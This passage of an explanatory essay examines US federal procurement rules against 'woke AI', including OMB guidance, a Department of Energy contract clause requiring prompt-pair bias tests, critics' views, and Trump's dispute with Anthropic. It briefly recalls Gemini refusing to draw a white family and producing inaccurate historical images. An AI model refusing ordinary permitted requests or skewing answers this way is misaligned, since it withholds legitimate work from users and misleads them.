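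Under these rules, an agency buying the Gemini of February 2024 might never have seen the instruction about ethnicities, because the system prompt is an optional item and none of the four basic items has to contain it. The reporting channel would have collected complaints only after the pictures had appeared, which is also how Google learned of the problem. For image generators, agencies have to apply the guidance to their document requests only "where practicable".

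Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a law firm's analysis, called the guidance the federal government's most significant regulation of AI so far, because Washington buys so much that its terms can affect how companies design products. The firm added that the guidance was relatively limited and did not ban any particular model. A critic in Lawfare thought it too weak, since it lets companies evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts "a free pass". The remark about existing contracts is slightly unfair, because agencies are supposed to add the new terms to them where practicable, at the latest before extending them.

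The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, contains a contract clause that is stricter than the guidance. The system's default answers must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. The contractor must test for systematic bias, give notice of changes likely to affect neutrality or accuracy, check compliance every year, and describe its system prompts if the government asks. If the contractor fails to fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure for future bids, or terminate the contract. Subcontractors must accept the same terms.

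Where feasible, the clause requires "prompt-pair" tests, which compare a model's answers to two similar requests. Comparing "draw a white family" with "draw a Black family" would have exposed Gemini's refusals. The method would probably have missed the German soldiers, because the fault was an inaccurate picture rather than a difference between two answers. The department's separate requirement to test accuracy before use might have caught them if the tests had included historical pictures.

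The letter keeps many requirements from AI ethics. The department's officials must consider civil rights before buying an AI system, and contractors must test for "demographic" as well as ideological bias and keep records of "bias and fairness testing". A company could plausibly cite its results on BBQ, the stereotype test that Chau considered extremely ideological, as evidence that it complied with the order against "woke AI". For now, the letter exempts the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

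### "Woke" as a charge against companies and laws

When Trump signed the order, the technologist Neil Sahota told NPR that it was "freaking tech companies out". He thought some might offer the government "anti-woke" versions of their chatbots with fewer safeguards. Other companies had little to change. Rozenshtein noted that Anthropic and xAI already published their system prompts, and he hoped the order would push Google and OpenAI to do the same. Anthropic's November 2025 test used pairs of political requests, the kind of evaluation that the budget office gave as an example a month later. There is no sign that the office took the idea from Anthropic, but a company with such results can show them to an agency.

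R Street applied the "woke AI" label to legislation as well as chatbots, arguing that the "more serious" problem was state laws like the one Colorado passed in May 2024 to prevent algorithms from discriminating. Such laws would bind private companies, while the order affected only federal contracts. Mowshowitz was happy for the federal government to pressure states over such laws, provided it left alone New York's RAISE Act, a bill about severe risks from the most advanced models. He worried that the Action Plan's wording was broad enough to cover that bill too.

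In the same month as Rufo's article, the Defense Department still gave Anthropic, the company he had singled out, a contract, along with Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. In February 2026, the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on Truth Social and told federal agencies to stop using its products.

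Neither restriction concerned race, sex or the accuracy of a chatbot's answers, and the order on woke AI gave no grounds for objecting to them. Trump was now using the word "woke" against serious restrictions, as Mowshowitz had feared, although Gemini's pictures played no visible part in the dispute.
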